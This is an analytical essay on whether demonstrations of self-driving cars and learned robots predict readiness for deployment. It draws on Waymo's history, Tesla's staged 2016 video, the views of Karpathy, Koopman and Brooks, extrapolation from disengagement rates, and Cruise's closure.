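# Do demonstrations predict when self-driving cars and learned robots are ready for use?

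## What a demonstration shows and what deployment requires

Self-driving cars and learned robots sense their surroundings and act on what they sense, with no person directing each movement. Engineers have demonstrated such machines since the 1980s, often impressively, but reliable service for customers has usually come much later, if at all. Investors, regulators and employers have reason to ask how well a good demonstration predicts when reliable service will follow, and people who build these machines disagree about the answer.

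Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has both demonstrated its cars and deployed them. In early 2009, when Waymo was still a project inside Google, Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, challenged its engineers to cover ten difficult 100-mile routes in California without human intervention. The team finished the first route in December 2009 and the last in the middle of 2010, according to Waymo's *In the driver's seat* (2020). A person sat at the wheel, ready to take over. Today anyone with the company's app in Phoenix, Houston or San Francisco can order a car at any hour, and on most trips nobody sits in the driver's seat, according to Waymo's *Frequently Asked Questions*. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) reports that the cars make more than half a million trips a week.

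The drives of 2009 and 2010 were demonstrations, in which a system does a task under conditions, and for a number of attempts, that its makers chose. The taxi service is a deployment, meaning regular operation for real users without a person standing by to prevent each failure. A system is ready when its developer has enough evidence that it will perform acceptably in deployment to justify starting. Steven Shladover, an engineer who has worked on transport automation for about fifty years, argued around 2021 in Scientific American's *‘Self-Driving’ Cars Begin to Emerge from a Cloud of Hype* that society as a whole has to decide what level of safety is acceptable. He also argued that developers had not yet agreed even on a method for showing that a system meets such a standard.

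### Four differences

Developers choose what a demonstration shows before the public sees it. In 2016 Tesla released a video of a Model X driving itself through the streets of Silicon Valley, with a caption stating that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. *Tesla Video Promoting Self-Driving Was Staged, Engineer Testifies* (Claims Journal, 2023) reports sworn testimony about how the company made the video from Ashok Elluswamy, the director of Tesla's Autopilot software. The team had mapped the route in three dimensions beforehand, and drivers took control during test runs. When the team tried to show the car parking with nobody in it, a test car hit a fence in Tesla's parking lot. Viewers saw none of this, only one successful drive, and could not tell how many attempts it had taken.

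A demonstration can be selective without being deceptive. Google's engineers took on routes that Waymo calls challenging, but they needed only one clean run on each, and a system that fails quite often can still produce a short string of clean runs. The routes totaled 1,000 miles. By February 2026, Waymo's fleet was driving more than four million miles a week, or about 1,000 miles every two and a half minutes.

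A second difference is the operational design domain, meaning the places, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the makers intend a system to work. A demonstration can succeed by handling one route on one day, but a deployed car has to handle whatever its domain contains, including the long tail of situations that are each rare but together common. Developers still choose narrow domains for deployed systems. Waymo, for example, serves only listed cities. Within those limits, though, customers decide when and where to go, and the company has to deal with whatever roadworks, storms and street parties occur.

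A self-driving system can sensibly be called ready only for a named domain, as Waymo's year on freeways illustrates. The company opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, stopped them in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones, and resumed them in late July. On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred its driverless cars from every freeway in the state, after three of them had entered a construction closure on US 101 and another had tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. Popa reports that Waymo then paused freeway rides in all its markets but kept its surface-street service running. The company and its regulator thus treat the same fleet as fit for surface streets but not for freeways.

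Human help can be hard to see in a demonstration. In a test vehicle, a safety driver takes over when the system is about to fail. A disengagement occurs each time the driver or the system switches off automated driving. A driverless car may still rely on remote assistance, in which people elsewhere answer its requests for advice or guide it around an obstacle. In teleoperation, the remote person does the driving. Human help is even harder to detect in robot videos, because a person off camera can move the robot's arms with hand controllers and the video will look much the same as if the robot had acted alone.

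In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, called the empty driver's seat in Waymo's cars "a little bit deceiving." He suggested that companies had moved the person to a place where passengers could not see them, though he said he had no inside knowledge of Waymo's operation. Waymo (2026) later reported that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any moment in February 2026, for 3,000 vehicles giving more than 400,000 rides a week. That comes to 11,760 hours of work a week, or about a minute and three-quarters per ride, and each ride accounted for roughly ten miles of driving. This is too little time for every car to have a hidden driver, but enough for a fair amount of occasional advice, which Waymo does not deny giving. In a letter to Senator Ed Markey, described in Reuters' *Waymo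 defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), the company stated that its staff had never driven its cars remotely on American roads, though some could prompt a stopped car to creep forward at two miles an hour. Markey had put similar questions to six other companies, and the subsequent report by the Office of Senator Markey still described the remote helpers' role as "little-understood."

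Demonstrations and deployments also differ in the consequences of failure. Tesla's collision with the fence damaged the fence and required another take. Waymo's entry into the closure on US 101 caused no injury or collision, by the company's account, but it still led to the loss of Waymo's freeway service across California. The earlier incidents had already led to a software recall covering 3,871 vehicles. Karpathy argues that the gap between a demonstration and a product is widest in work where one failure can injure somebody. Many robot tasks are more forgiving. A robot that drops a towel can pick it up if it notices, so a success rate that would be unacceptable in a taxi might be tolerable in a laundry.

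### Driver assistance and driverless operation

Much public confusion about readiness comes from two kinds of product that look alike from the outside. Driver assistance may steer, brake and change lanes for an entire journey, but a human remains the driver and must supervise it at all times to catch its mistakes. In driverless operation, nobody at the wheel has that duty. Waymo calls its driverless miles "rider-only".

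The usual scale comes from the engineering body SAE International, whose *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sets out six levels, from 0 to 5. At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed while the driver monitors it. From Level 3 upwards the system does all of the driving while it is engaged. Level 3 requires a person ready to take over, Level 4 requires no one within a limited domain, and Level 5 requires no one anywhere. The plain-language guide *Driving Automation Definitions* points out that the levels describe features rather than vehicles, because a car's feature may be switched off or unavailable on a given road. A level also records who is responsible for the driving, not how well the system drives, so a Level 2 feature is still Level 2 even if it takes a car across a city without the driver touching the controls.

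A smooth supervised trip is weak evidence that a car can drive unsupervised. Shladover writes that a system with no driver behind it has to avoid every hazard by itself, so it needs a much higher level of safety assurance than one that a person supervises. Product names have obscured this difference. Tesla sold a feature called "Full Self-Driving" that needed constant supervision, and Shladover writes that this caused enough confusion for Waymo to announce it would stop using the term "self-driving" for its own cars.

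### Learned systems and policies

Waymo divides the work of its driving software into four questions: where the car is, what is around it, what will happen next, and what the car should do. Programmers can write rules for some of this, such as stopping at a red light. In a learned system, the behaviour comes largely from models trained on data instead. Engineers collect many examples, such as recordings of people driving or guiding a robot arm through a task, and a training algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs fit the examples. Some systems also learn by trial and error in simulation.

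In robotics, a policy is the trained model that turns what a robot senses into what it does. A typical policy takes in camera images and the robot's joint positions and outputs the next small movement, several times a second or faster.

Learning changes what we can conclude from a demonstration. An engineer can read a hand-written rule and work out which cases it covers, but nobody can do that with the millions of parameters in a learned policy. People have to test the policy to find out where it works, and success in one kitchen may not carry over to the kitchen next door.

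### Counting in nines

Engineers describe reliability in nines. Each nine is a tenfold cut in the failure rate, so 90% success is one nine, 99% is two, and 99.9% is three. The differences look small as percentages but matter in a busy service. InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* reported in early 2026 that Waymo had reached 500,000 paid rides a week. At that volume, a 90% success rate would mean 50,000 failed rides a week, 99% would mean 5,000, and 99.9% would mean 500.

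| Rides that succeed | Nines | Failed rides per week |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 50,000 |
| 99% | 2 | 5,000 |
| 99.9% | 3 | 500 |
| 99.99% | 4 | 50 |
| 99.999% | 5 | 5 |

An observer who took ten rides would probably notice the difference between the top row and the second, but would need thousands of rides to tell the third row from the fourth. The operator, its insurers and the police would notice that difference every week. Karpathy counts a demonstration that works 90% of the time as only the first nine, and thinks each additional nine takes about as much work as the one before.

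Patel gave a rough figure for human drivers of one mistake every 400,000 miles. At ten miles a ride, that is one mistake in 40,000 rides, or between four and five nines. The estimate is loose because, like any count of nines, it depends on what counts as a mistake. The same service might have two nines if a failure means getting stuck at a junction and six if it means a collision.

It matters just as much whether success is measured per step or per task. Suppose a robot needs ten steps to pack a box, succeeds at each step 99% of the time, and cannot recover from an error. If the errors are independent, it packs the whole box about 90% of the time (0.99^10). With 20 steps, the figure falls to about 82%. A video of one deft grasp, even a typical one, therefore does not show how reliably the robot would complete the whole job.

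### Three questions that run together

Arguments about demonstrations often go wrong because the two sides are answering different questions.

One question is whether a machine can do the task at all. According to X, the Alphabet research laboratory that housed the project, the Google team had to show in 2009 that it could. Demonstrations are very good at answering this question, because a single honest success is enough, however many failures came first. Elluswamy defended the Tesla video on these grounds, saying it was meant to portray what Tesla could build into the system, not what customers could buy in 2016.

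Predicting when a system will be reliable enough requires a failure rate, a domain and a standard, and a demonstration gives at best a hint of the failure rate. Waymo made this point in 2020 when it released old footage from its own archive, remarking that such videos are fun to make but that the real challenge is scaling to millions of safe rides.

A self-driving service can be safe enough to run for years before anyone can say when it will be common and profitable. In February 2026, announcing a $16 billion funding round, Waymo (2026) said it was "no longer proving a concept" and was "scaling a commercial reality". Four months earlier, Karpathy had told Patel that self-driving was nowhere near done. The two statements are partly compatible, because Waymo was describing a working service that gave 15 million rides in 2025, while Karpathy had in mind a world in which people no longer need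 a driving licence. He thought the existing cars were few and uneconomical.

The finances so far support Karpathy's second point. Hong (2026) reports in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* that Waymo operated in 15 American cities by October 2026, but the Alphabet division that contains it lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter. The division includes other businesses, so the loss is not Waymo's alone. Driving without passengers is part of the difficulty. Hubbard (2026) found in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carried no passenger, in a quarter that included its busiest month in the state.

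There are three main views of how much a demonstration shows about the middle question, when a system will be reliable enough. Karpathy is a leading proponent of the view that it is weak evidence, because most of the work lies in dealing with failures too rare to appear in a demonstration. Others hold that reliability improves at a measurable rate after a demonstration, so one can estimate the delay before deployment. Still others expect end-to-end models, single trained networks that turn sensor data into actions, to make that delay much shorter than it was for the first driverless cars.

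## The case that demonstrations say little about readiness

In 2013 or 2014 (he has given both dates), Andrej Karpathy rode in a Google self-driving car that drove the streets and highways of Palo Alto for about half an hour without help. He concluded that self-driving was imminent (Electrek, 2025), but twelve years later engineers were still working on it. He told Patel that demonstrations of any kind now leave him extremely unimpressed, especially those prepared for an audience. He is only a little more impressed by those a visitor can interact with.

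Arithmetic supports his conclusion. Suppose the drive covered 20 miles. A car that fails every ten miles on average would finish without a failure about one time in seven. A car that fails every 1,000 miles would do so 98% of the time, and one that fails every million miles would almost always do so. A perfect ride is therefore fair evidence against the first car but doesn't help distinguish the other two.

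### The march of nines

Karpathy calls the road from demonstration to product a "march of nines", in which each added nine of reliability takes as much work as the last. If a product needs five nines, a demonstration that succeeds 90% of the time comes after only a fifth of the work. By his reckoning, the other four nines would take four times as much work as the first, though outsiders who see a machine that nearly always succeeds expect the rest to go quickly. His evidence is his five years at Tesla, during which he thinks the team got through two or three nines, with more still to go. He admitted that he did not know the exact number.

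Karpathy extends his point about harmful failures from driving to production software, the programs that businesses and the public rely on. A mistake there can open a security hole and leak the personal records of millions of people, and he considers the possible harm almost unbounded. He exempts "vibe coding", in which a person has a model write a casual program and hardly checks it. Patel observes that a human driver goes about seven years between mistakes, and that a coding agent would produce the equivalent of seven years' output in far less time. Karpathy adds that driving is only one of thousands of things people do, so general software work offers many more ways to fail. He accepts that software should spread faster than cars because it is easy to copy and change.

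Karpathy's extension of the argument to software soon ran into difficulty. Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* quotes him in 2026 urging people to look again at coding agents "as of December", because they had changed fundamentally and really begun to work. December was about two months after his conversation with Patel, so an agent can evidently become useful much faster than a constant march of nines would suggest. But Karpathy still expected a person to direct the agent and understand what it built, so the change resembles better driver assistance more than driverless operation. It doesn't show how long an unsupervised agent would need to reach the reliability that a database of personal records requires.

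### Why rare failures hide

Safety engineers have an explanation for why the later nines of reliability take longer to reach. Imagine two self-driving systems that each fail once every 1,000 miles. System A has one kind of failure, perhaps a type of junction it misreads. System B has 1,000 kinds, each occurring once in a million miles. One might involve a mattress in the fast lane, and another a truck carrying traffic lights.

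Engineers drive each system for 10,000 miles and repair every kind of failure they see. Each system fails about ten times. All of A's failures have the same cause, so one successful repair eliminates them. B's failures very probably have ten different causes, and after ten repairs, 990 of its 1,000 causes of failure remain.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of failure | 1 | 1,000 |
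| Miles between failures of any one kind | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Miles between failures of all kinds | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Failures in 10,000 test miles | about 10 | about 10 |
| Kinds found and repaired | 1 | about 10 |
| Miles between failures after repairs | no known failures left | about 1,010 |

Before the repairs, each system has a 90% chance of completing a 100-mile demonstration without a failure, so nobody watching could tell them apart. But one needs only a single repair to succeed, while about 99% of the other's faults are still undiscovered. An engineer could distinguish them by checking whether the causes in the failure log repeat, but a video of a clean run doesn't include that log.

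The argument comes from Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years. In *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), a talk at a NASA workshop, he imagined a billion miles of testing with a dangerous surprise every million miles. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, testers will see each kind about ten times and, with luck, fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, testers will see 1% of them, and after all the repairs the car will still meet a surprise every 1.01 million miles. Koopman argued in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that when there are so many rare kinds of surprise, repeatedly driving, failing and fixing might never be enough to make a car acceptably safe. The car would also need a way to detect that it had met something new.

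In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026), Koopman expected some rare situations to be strange, but many combine ordinary things in unusual ways. A driver can stop and then go at a stop sign on a fixed pole with a pedestrian leaning on it, but must wait at one held by a construction worker until the worker turns it round. A training set may contain plenty of signs, poles and people but too few examples that show this difference. Koopman concludes that the number of such cases is infinite for practical purposes, so the useful question is whether developers can catch enough of them to make the remaining risk tolerable.

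The worked example also makes both systems look better than they are, because it is based on the assumption that every repair succeeds. Koopman cites a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help train Waymo's cars to stop for its buses. He suspects, but doesn't claim to know, that end-to-end learning makes bad behavior hard to remove because engineers have to guess which new training data will change it.

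In his view, companies have quietly accepted that they cannot train for every situation and have hired remote assistants to supply the common sense the cars lack. This works only if the car detects that it needs help, and learned systems tend to be overconfident in the situations they were never trained on. A demonstration that goes well doesn't show whether the car can do this, because it never had to.

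### Brooks on robots and time

Rodney Brooks reached similar conclusions by building and selling robots. He formerly directed MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory and co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and Robust.AI, which makes warehouse robots. In *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale*, a talk subtitled "Robot Demo Videos are Not Sufficient", Brooks (2025) gave a rule of thumb that a robot technology needs at least ten years of steady improvement after a laboratory demonstration before it works 99.9% of the time at low cost. Each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99.9% to 99.99%, takes another ten years.

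Brooks had explained why the year before, in *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Robotics*. In a laboratory, graduate students have worked hard on an idea and do all they can to help the robot through its demonstration. A customer has no such team when the robot attempts the same job for the 8,354th time. By then, objects will be in slightly different places, people will behave unpredictably, and the forces on the robot will vary. Videos hide this and seldom show how general the method is. Some makers also speed up the footage.

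Brooks gives an example from his own field in *Deployment at scale takes decades*. In 1985 he and a French team independently published the idea of loop closing, in which a robot corrects its map when it recognises a place it has visited before. He recalls that hundreds of people worked on the method for the next 20 years and that it took about 30 to start becoming practical. Cheap graphics processors eventually made the camera-based version work at scale, and his company's robots depend on it. He advises readers to "just laugh" at anyone who has a barely working laboratory demonstration and promises to change the world in two years.

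Brooks set out the wider pattern in August 2026. Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, separates four processes that forecasters tend to confuse:

- A research idea takes ten to twenty years, sometimes longer, to reach a solid laboratory demonstration.
- Hype can carry an idea from obscurity to the business pages very quickly, and then fade.
- Mass adoption of a well-engineered product takes 20 years or more even for software, and longer for hardware.
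- Reshaping the economy takes over 50 years of continuous use at scale.

Brooks's example of slow adoption in software is Linux, an operating system begun in 1991 that Microsoft adopted only in 2012. His hardware example is self-driving. He first heard about a demonstration of it in a 1987 talk, and he still considers its scale tiny. His list of processes leaves out the interval that matters most here, between a demonstration, where the first process ends, and a finished product, where the third begins. That interval appears only in his rule of ten years to 99.9%.

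A reader objected that such cycles were getting shorter, and Brooks replied that people always believe their own time is different. This is a reasonable warning against wishful thinking, but it does not answer the objection. A list of slow historical cases would not show whether adoption times were shortening, and he offered no measurement of the trend. Not all of his most confident claims about AI have lasted. In 2024 he wrote in *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence* that large language models cannot reason at all, which is very hard to defend now.

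### Performance and competence

Brooks also offers an explanation for why people who know that videos are selective still infer too much from them. When a stranger gives us clear directions, we assume they can also explain how to pay for the bus. This is usually a safe inference, because certain abilities tend to go together in people. In *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (MIT Technology Review, 2017), Brooks argued that the same inference fails for machines, because observers see one performance and credit the machine with the general competence of a person who could do the same thing.

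In 2017, Brooks gave the example of a program that could label a photograph as people playing Frisbee in a park. A person who could do that would also know roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether anyone can eat one, but the program had no such knowledge. Brooks (2015) had made the same point in *Mistaking Performance For Competence* about chess programs, which beat every human player but could not explain a move.

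Those examples are out of date, because current models that combine vision and language can answer questions about Frisbees. The mistake is still easy to make with robots. Someone who sees a person fold a shirt can assume that the person could fold a larger one, or carry on after dropping it. A robot that folds one shirt on video may have neither ability. Similarly, after a smooth hour in traffic, most passengers would assume that a driver knows what a shadow is. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, the engineer Missy Cummings argues that driving software lacks a person's grasp of context, and gives the example of a car that brakes suddenly for a shadow.

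Brooks concludes that developers should put a box around a system, in effect defining its operating domain, and control where people use it. A demonstration can therefore be good evidence about a deployment that closely resembles it, such as the same robot doing the same task on the same parts. It becomes weaker evidence as the operating domain widens.

### Is equal work per nine a law?

Karpathy presents the rule as a lesson from experience and cites no measurements. Other practitioners' figures fit it poorly. Karpathy's two or three nines in five years come to about two years each, while Brooks allows a decade for every nine beyond the third. Summify's *Waymo Co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov*, a machine-written summary of an interview, reports that Dolgov considers a working demonstration at most 1% of the work. If a taxi service needed five nines and each took equal work, a demonstration that reached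 the first nine would be 20% of it. Dolgov's figure, if the summary is accurate, implies that the later nines take far more work than the first.

In the long-tail model, the rule holds for test miles if all the faults are equally rare, as in System B. About 2.3 million miles would then expose 90% of the faults, and fixing those would add one nine. Another 2.3 million miles would expose 90% of the remainder and add a second. The first nine would take 900 repairs, though, and the second only 90. Real faults are unlikely to be equally rare, so the common ones would appear first, the rest would take longer to find, and each nine would take more miles than the last.

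Calendar time also depends on fleet size, which grows. Ten test cars that each cover 100,000 miles a year would need more than two years to drive 2.3 million miles. Waymo's fleet drove that far every four days in early 2026. A company with a large service can find rare faults much faster than one with a few prototypes, so progress may speed up after deployment even though the remaining faults are harder to find. The idea that each nine of reliability takes equal work is best treated as an impression that fits some projects for part of their history.

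This argument would be weaker if a developer published failure rates over several years, for a fixed domain and with a fixed definition of failure, and they showed that each tenfold reduction in failures took less time than the one before. It would also be weaker if several companies went from a first public demonstration to unsupervised service within a year or two, in a job where mistakes have serious consequences. If the companies with the best demonstrations usually deployed first, that would count against the broader claim that demonstrations reveal little about readiness.

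The sceptics' argument is better for questioning confident dates than for setting them. In *Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, Koopman (2023) told Congress that self-driving technology would easily need five years to mature, or perhaps 25. In 2026 he thought developers were easily a decade from an acceptable level of remaining risk, if they could reach it at all. Brooks has also made dated predictions and, unlike most forecasters, scores them in public.

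### Whether general models change the argument

The long-tail argument assumes that engineers must find and fix faults one at a time, and that assumption has become less secure. Patel raised this objection with Karpathy, suggesting that much of the decade self-driving took went into basic perception and enough common sense to handle something slightly unfamiliar, such as a person waving cars down the road. Modern language and vision models already have a good deal of this, so deploying one in a new field might be like taking a working self-driving car to a new city, which is hard but does not take ten years.

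Karpathy agreed in part. He said that current models generalise more than a special-purpose driving system but remain fallible, and he doubted that anyone was getting "magical generalization" out of the box. Brooks writes that people handle tornadoes and windblown sheets of styrofoam by using general abilities unrelated to driving, and that developers must train a system for each such event unless it also has general abilities. He may be conceding more than he intends, because his reasoning implies that a system with those abilities would not need training for each event.

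Driving in many countries or cities is some evidence that learned driving carries over to new places, but it doesn't show how often a system would fail with nobody ready to take over. *Cybercab Scale-up* (Paxton, 2026) notes that Tesla offers its Autopilot in many countries and that Wayve, which relies similarly on learning, once drove through 90 cities in 90 days. But Autopilot is driver assistance, and Wayve's tour was itself a demonstration.

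Developers can also use simulation to look for rare faults before they occur on the road. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes heavy use of closed-loop simulation, in which the simulated traffic reacts to the car. Waymo reports tens of billions of simulated miles. If a simulator contained all of System B's faults, each would appear about a thousand times in a billion miles. Koopman objected in 2018 that simulation tests only what its designers have thought of. He now expects generative AI to help by producing unusual combinations, but doubts that it will be enough. In 2026, Waymo's cars still drove into freeway construction zones, which are not unusual.

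Waymo does not think that better models remove the need for long, gradual work on reliability. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that purely end-to-end systems had failed to meet the company's safety bar at its scale of operation. Axios pointed out that this position also favours a company with a 15-year head start. Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving technology, has a theoretical reason for caution. Its researchers analysed a simplified model of learning in which situations have several acceptable responses and many situations are rare, and found that learning from more data gets harder for the rare situations. They conjecture that deep networks do worse than the simplified model, but have not measured this in real systems.

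Developers could test whether System B's 1,000 faults come from a few underlying weaknesses. They could keep certain kinds of rare situation out of the training data, make the model larger or train it on more of everything else, and check whether its failure rate on the missing kinds also falls. If that rate fell nearly as fast as the failure rate on familiar situations, the answer would be yes, and B would be much closer to System A than it appeared from its failure log. If it barely moved, engineers would have to find the faults one by one.

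## The case that demonstrations lead to deployment after a measurable delay

The Google car that impressed Karpathy more than a decade ago led to a taxi service open to the public, though much later than he expected. Some engineers and forecasters consider this normal. They think early demonstrations correctly showed where the technology was heading and people misjudged only the date. They also think anyone who keeps measuring the right quantity can estimate the remaining delay.

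Dmitri Dolgov, now Waymo's co-chief executive and one of the first engineers on the Google project, told podcast host John Collison in March 2026 that Waymo had left scientific research behind and was scaling up around the world. He saw no gaps in the core technology and could not think of any aspect of driving that it did not support. But engineering work remained. Before Waymo could use its San Francisco system in London, it had to collect local data, adapt the software and validate the result. Driving on the left was easy for a computer, but cold winters required heating elements, cleaning equipment and a good deal of work on controlling the car on slippery roads.

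His evidence is the shrinking interval between launches. Waymo took about eight years to go from its first trips with nobody at the wheel to carrying public riders in four cities. In early 2026, it opened service in four more on one day. Dolgov explained that Waymo prepares its cars for conditions, such as freeways, fog or dense traffic, rather than for particular cities. If the cars can already handle a city's conditions, starting service there takes much less work.

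Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, held a looser version of this view and lost bets on it. In early 2016 he began betting at even odds that the public could take self-driving taxis in ten American cities by July 2023. He had no failure data, but he reasoned that seven years is a long time and that people were too confident the technology's limitations would last. When the bets came due, he conceded in *Self driving car bets* (Christiano, 2023) that only Phoenix might have met the standard in time. He concluded that the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" was much bigger than it looked from outside, and that he should have given the bet a 30–40% chance.

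He still expected self-driving services to spread. In July 2023 he gave a median of two and a half years for them to reach ten of the 50 largest American cities, or about January 2026. Waymo had public riders in ten cities by March 2026, so his second forecast missed by a few months and his first by nearly three years. The second was also easier, because Waymo was already running a service and he only had to guess how fast it would spread.

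### Waymo's growth since 2020

Waymo first ran cars with nobody at the wheel on public roads around Phoenix in 2017 and opened a paid driverless service there in 2020, as Dolgov recalled in The Michigan Engineer's *Waymo co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov discusses “prescience and patience”*. Growth was slow for several years, then rapid. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported more than 150,000 paid rides a week in January 2025, with about 700 cars. Waymo later announced 250,000 in April 2025, more than 400,000 in early February 2026 and 500,000 in late March, according to announcements collected by the forecasting company FutureSearch.

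The number of cities rose too. Waymo served six metropolitan areas in February 2026 and had public riders in ten cities in March. Denver, San Diego and Tampa brought the total to 14 on 2 September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*), and it reached 15 by the end of October. In October, Waymo also added nearly 250 square miles to its existing service areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

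### Working out a date

The reasoning behind extrapolation is simplest when the measured quantity is the distance between failures. Suppose a fleet drives d miles between failures today, and its engineers multiply that distance by the same factor, g, every year. After t years the fleet will drive d × g^t miles between failures. It will therefore reach a target distance D after

t = log(D/d) / log(g)

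years. The method needs a starting point, a growth factor and a target.

California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report their disengagements. Waymo (2019) reported an average of one disengagement per 5,595 miles in 2017 and one per about 11,000 miles in 2018, so the distance nearly doubled in a year. Patel's rough figure for human drivers is one mistake every 400,000 miles. To match that, Waymo's distance would have to grow 36-fold, which would take 5.2 years if it doubled every year. An analyst working in early 2019 would therefore have predicted that Waymo would match human drivers in 2023.

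That analyst would have had little reason to be sure of the doubling. *The Numbers Don't Lie* (Davies, 2017) reports that Waymo's cars drove 636,000 miles with 124 disengagements in 2016, or one every 5,100 miles. The distance between disengagements grew by only 9% in 2017, then doubled in 2018. Axios' *By the numbers* (2019) reports that Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, tripled its distance to 5,205 miles in 2018. The table shows how many years after 2018 a fleet starting at 11,000 miles would take to reach three targets at different rates of growth.

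| Yearly growth factor | 100,000 miles | 400,000 miles | 4 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 23 | 38 | 62 |
| 1.5 | 5.4 | 8.9 | 14.5 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 5.2 | 8.5 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 5.4 |

If the distance grows by half each year instead of doubling, the predicted date for reaching 400,000 miles moves from 2023 to 2027. If it grows by 10% a year, close to what Waymo achieved between 2016 and 2017, the date moves to the 2050s. Raising the target tenfold adds 3.3 years if the distance doubles each year and 5.7 years if it grows by half.

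If reliability grows by a constant factor each year, every tenfold stricter target, or additional nine, takes the same number of years to reach. This expresses Karpathy's march of nines in years. Optimists and sceptics can therefore agree on the arithmetic but disagree about whether anyone can know the growth factor in advance.

Dolgov's remarks give reason to doubt that it stays constant. He cited an engineers' rule of thumb that each additional nine "takes 10x more". If that refers to effort, a developer can add nines at a steady pace only by multiplying its effort tenfold for each one. Waymo has recently managed something like this, growing its fleet from about 700 cars in January 2025 to 4,488 in November 2026, but no company can do it indefinitely.

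Dolgov also described the move from Waymo's fourth-generation system to its fifth as a "big discontinuous jump". The fourth generation used many small models, while the fifth made AI the backbone of the system. When Collison asked whether Waymo could have succeeded in 2015 with today's knowledge, Dolgov said no, because the later breakthroughs in AI and computing were critical. Part of the delay was therefore a wait for inventions, some of them made by other people, and the older system's failure rates could not have shown when those would come or how much they would help.

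Dolgov added that such breakthroughs mainly change the early part of the curve. They make it easier to get started, but going the full distance remains very hard. If he is right, they bring demonstrations forward by more than deployments. A newcomer could then produce in one year a demonstration that took Google's engineers several years, and still face much of the work that Google had to do afterward. Waymo's delay between demonstration and deployment would be a poor estimate of the newcomer's.

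### Choosing the target

Waymo removed the driver from its cars around Phoenix in 2017, before its test cars had reached the 400,000-mile target. Its Californian test cars averaged a disengagement every 5,595 miles that year. If that figure had kept doubling each year, it would have been about 44,000 miles, a ninth of the target, when Waymo opened its paid service in 2020. The 2023 date was therefore about three years too late.

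The two places were different operating domains, which explains some of the gap. Dolgov described Chandler, the Phoenix suburb where the service began, as medium to low in complexity. The prediction looks much better for San Francisco, where California allowed Waymo to charge for driverless rides at all hours in August 2023. But to make that prediction in 2019, the analyst would have had to choose San Francisco, doubling and 400,000 miles, and the public figures gave no reason to prefer that combination to the others in the table.

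Disengagements are also an imperfect measure of a car's mistakes. A cautious safety driver may take over unnecessarily, and Waymo argued in 2019 that disengagements alone were not enough to measure progress. So 400,000 miles between disengagements might be far more than a safe service needs, or far less if safety drivers miss some of the car's errors.

The predicted date also depends on how deployment is defined. In 2023, Christiano's median estimate was two and a half years, or three and a half if the service also had to cover more than half of the commutes in each city. Dolgov avoids predicting when cars will reach Level 5, the top of the SAE scale. The programmer John Carmack has bet $10,000 that Level 5 cars will be available to passengers in major cities by January 2030, according to Coding Horror's *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet*.

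### The programmes that stopped

Waymo's history is well known partly because the company succeeded. Axios counted 48 developers testing on California's public roads in 2018. A list of delays that covered only the developers that opened a service to the public would leave out the programmes that closed before doing so.

Cruise is the most instructive of these cases because its trend was steeper than Waymo's. VentureBeat's *California DMV releases latest batch of autonomous vehicle disengagement reports* says Cruise drove 20,110 miles per disengagement in the second half of 2019, nearly four times its average for 2018. If it had kept tripling that distance each year, it would have passed 400,000 miles in 2022. In August 2023 California allowed Cruise, like Waymo, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco. *Cruise shuts down self driving cars due to California safety concerns*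 reports that within days a Cruise taxi hit an emergency vehicle and the state ordered the company to halve its fleet. In a later, more serious crash, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) reports that regulators concluded Cruise had not been fully truthful about that crash and that General Motors closed the company in December 2024.

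Extrapolating from Cruise's test figures would have roughly predicted when it started charging for driverless rides, but not its later closure. The closure depended on one crash, the company's dealings with its regulators and its owner's decision to stop, none of which appears in a trend of miles per disengagement. Forecasters have to combine their estimate of the delay with the chance that a programme never finishes, which they cannot estimate from Waymo's record.

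The survivor objection is weaker against the more modest claim that failure rates help to identify who will deploy first. Among the developers that Axios compared for 2018, Waymo and Cruise drove farthest between disengagements, and they were the two companies that received permission in San Francisco five years later. Apple had the shortest distance, with a disengagement every 1.1 miles. *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* reports 5,328 disengagements in 1,116,605 miles of testing by all manufacturers in California between 2014 and 2017, or one every 210 miles. Waymo's average distance in 2016 was about 24 times as long. In February 2017, the headline of 4brad's *California publishes robocar "intervention" reports* already described Google as ridiculously far ahead, although one reader replied that the numbers were very hard to make sense of.

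This evidence counts against the broad claim that early performance reveals little about readiness, but it comes from logs of hundreds of thousands of miles, not from a video or a half-hour ride.

### Rides as a measure of ability

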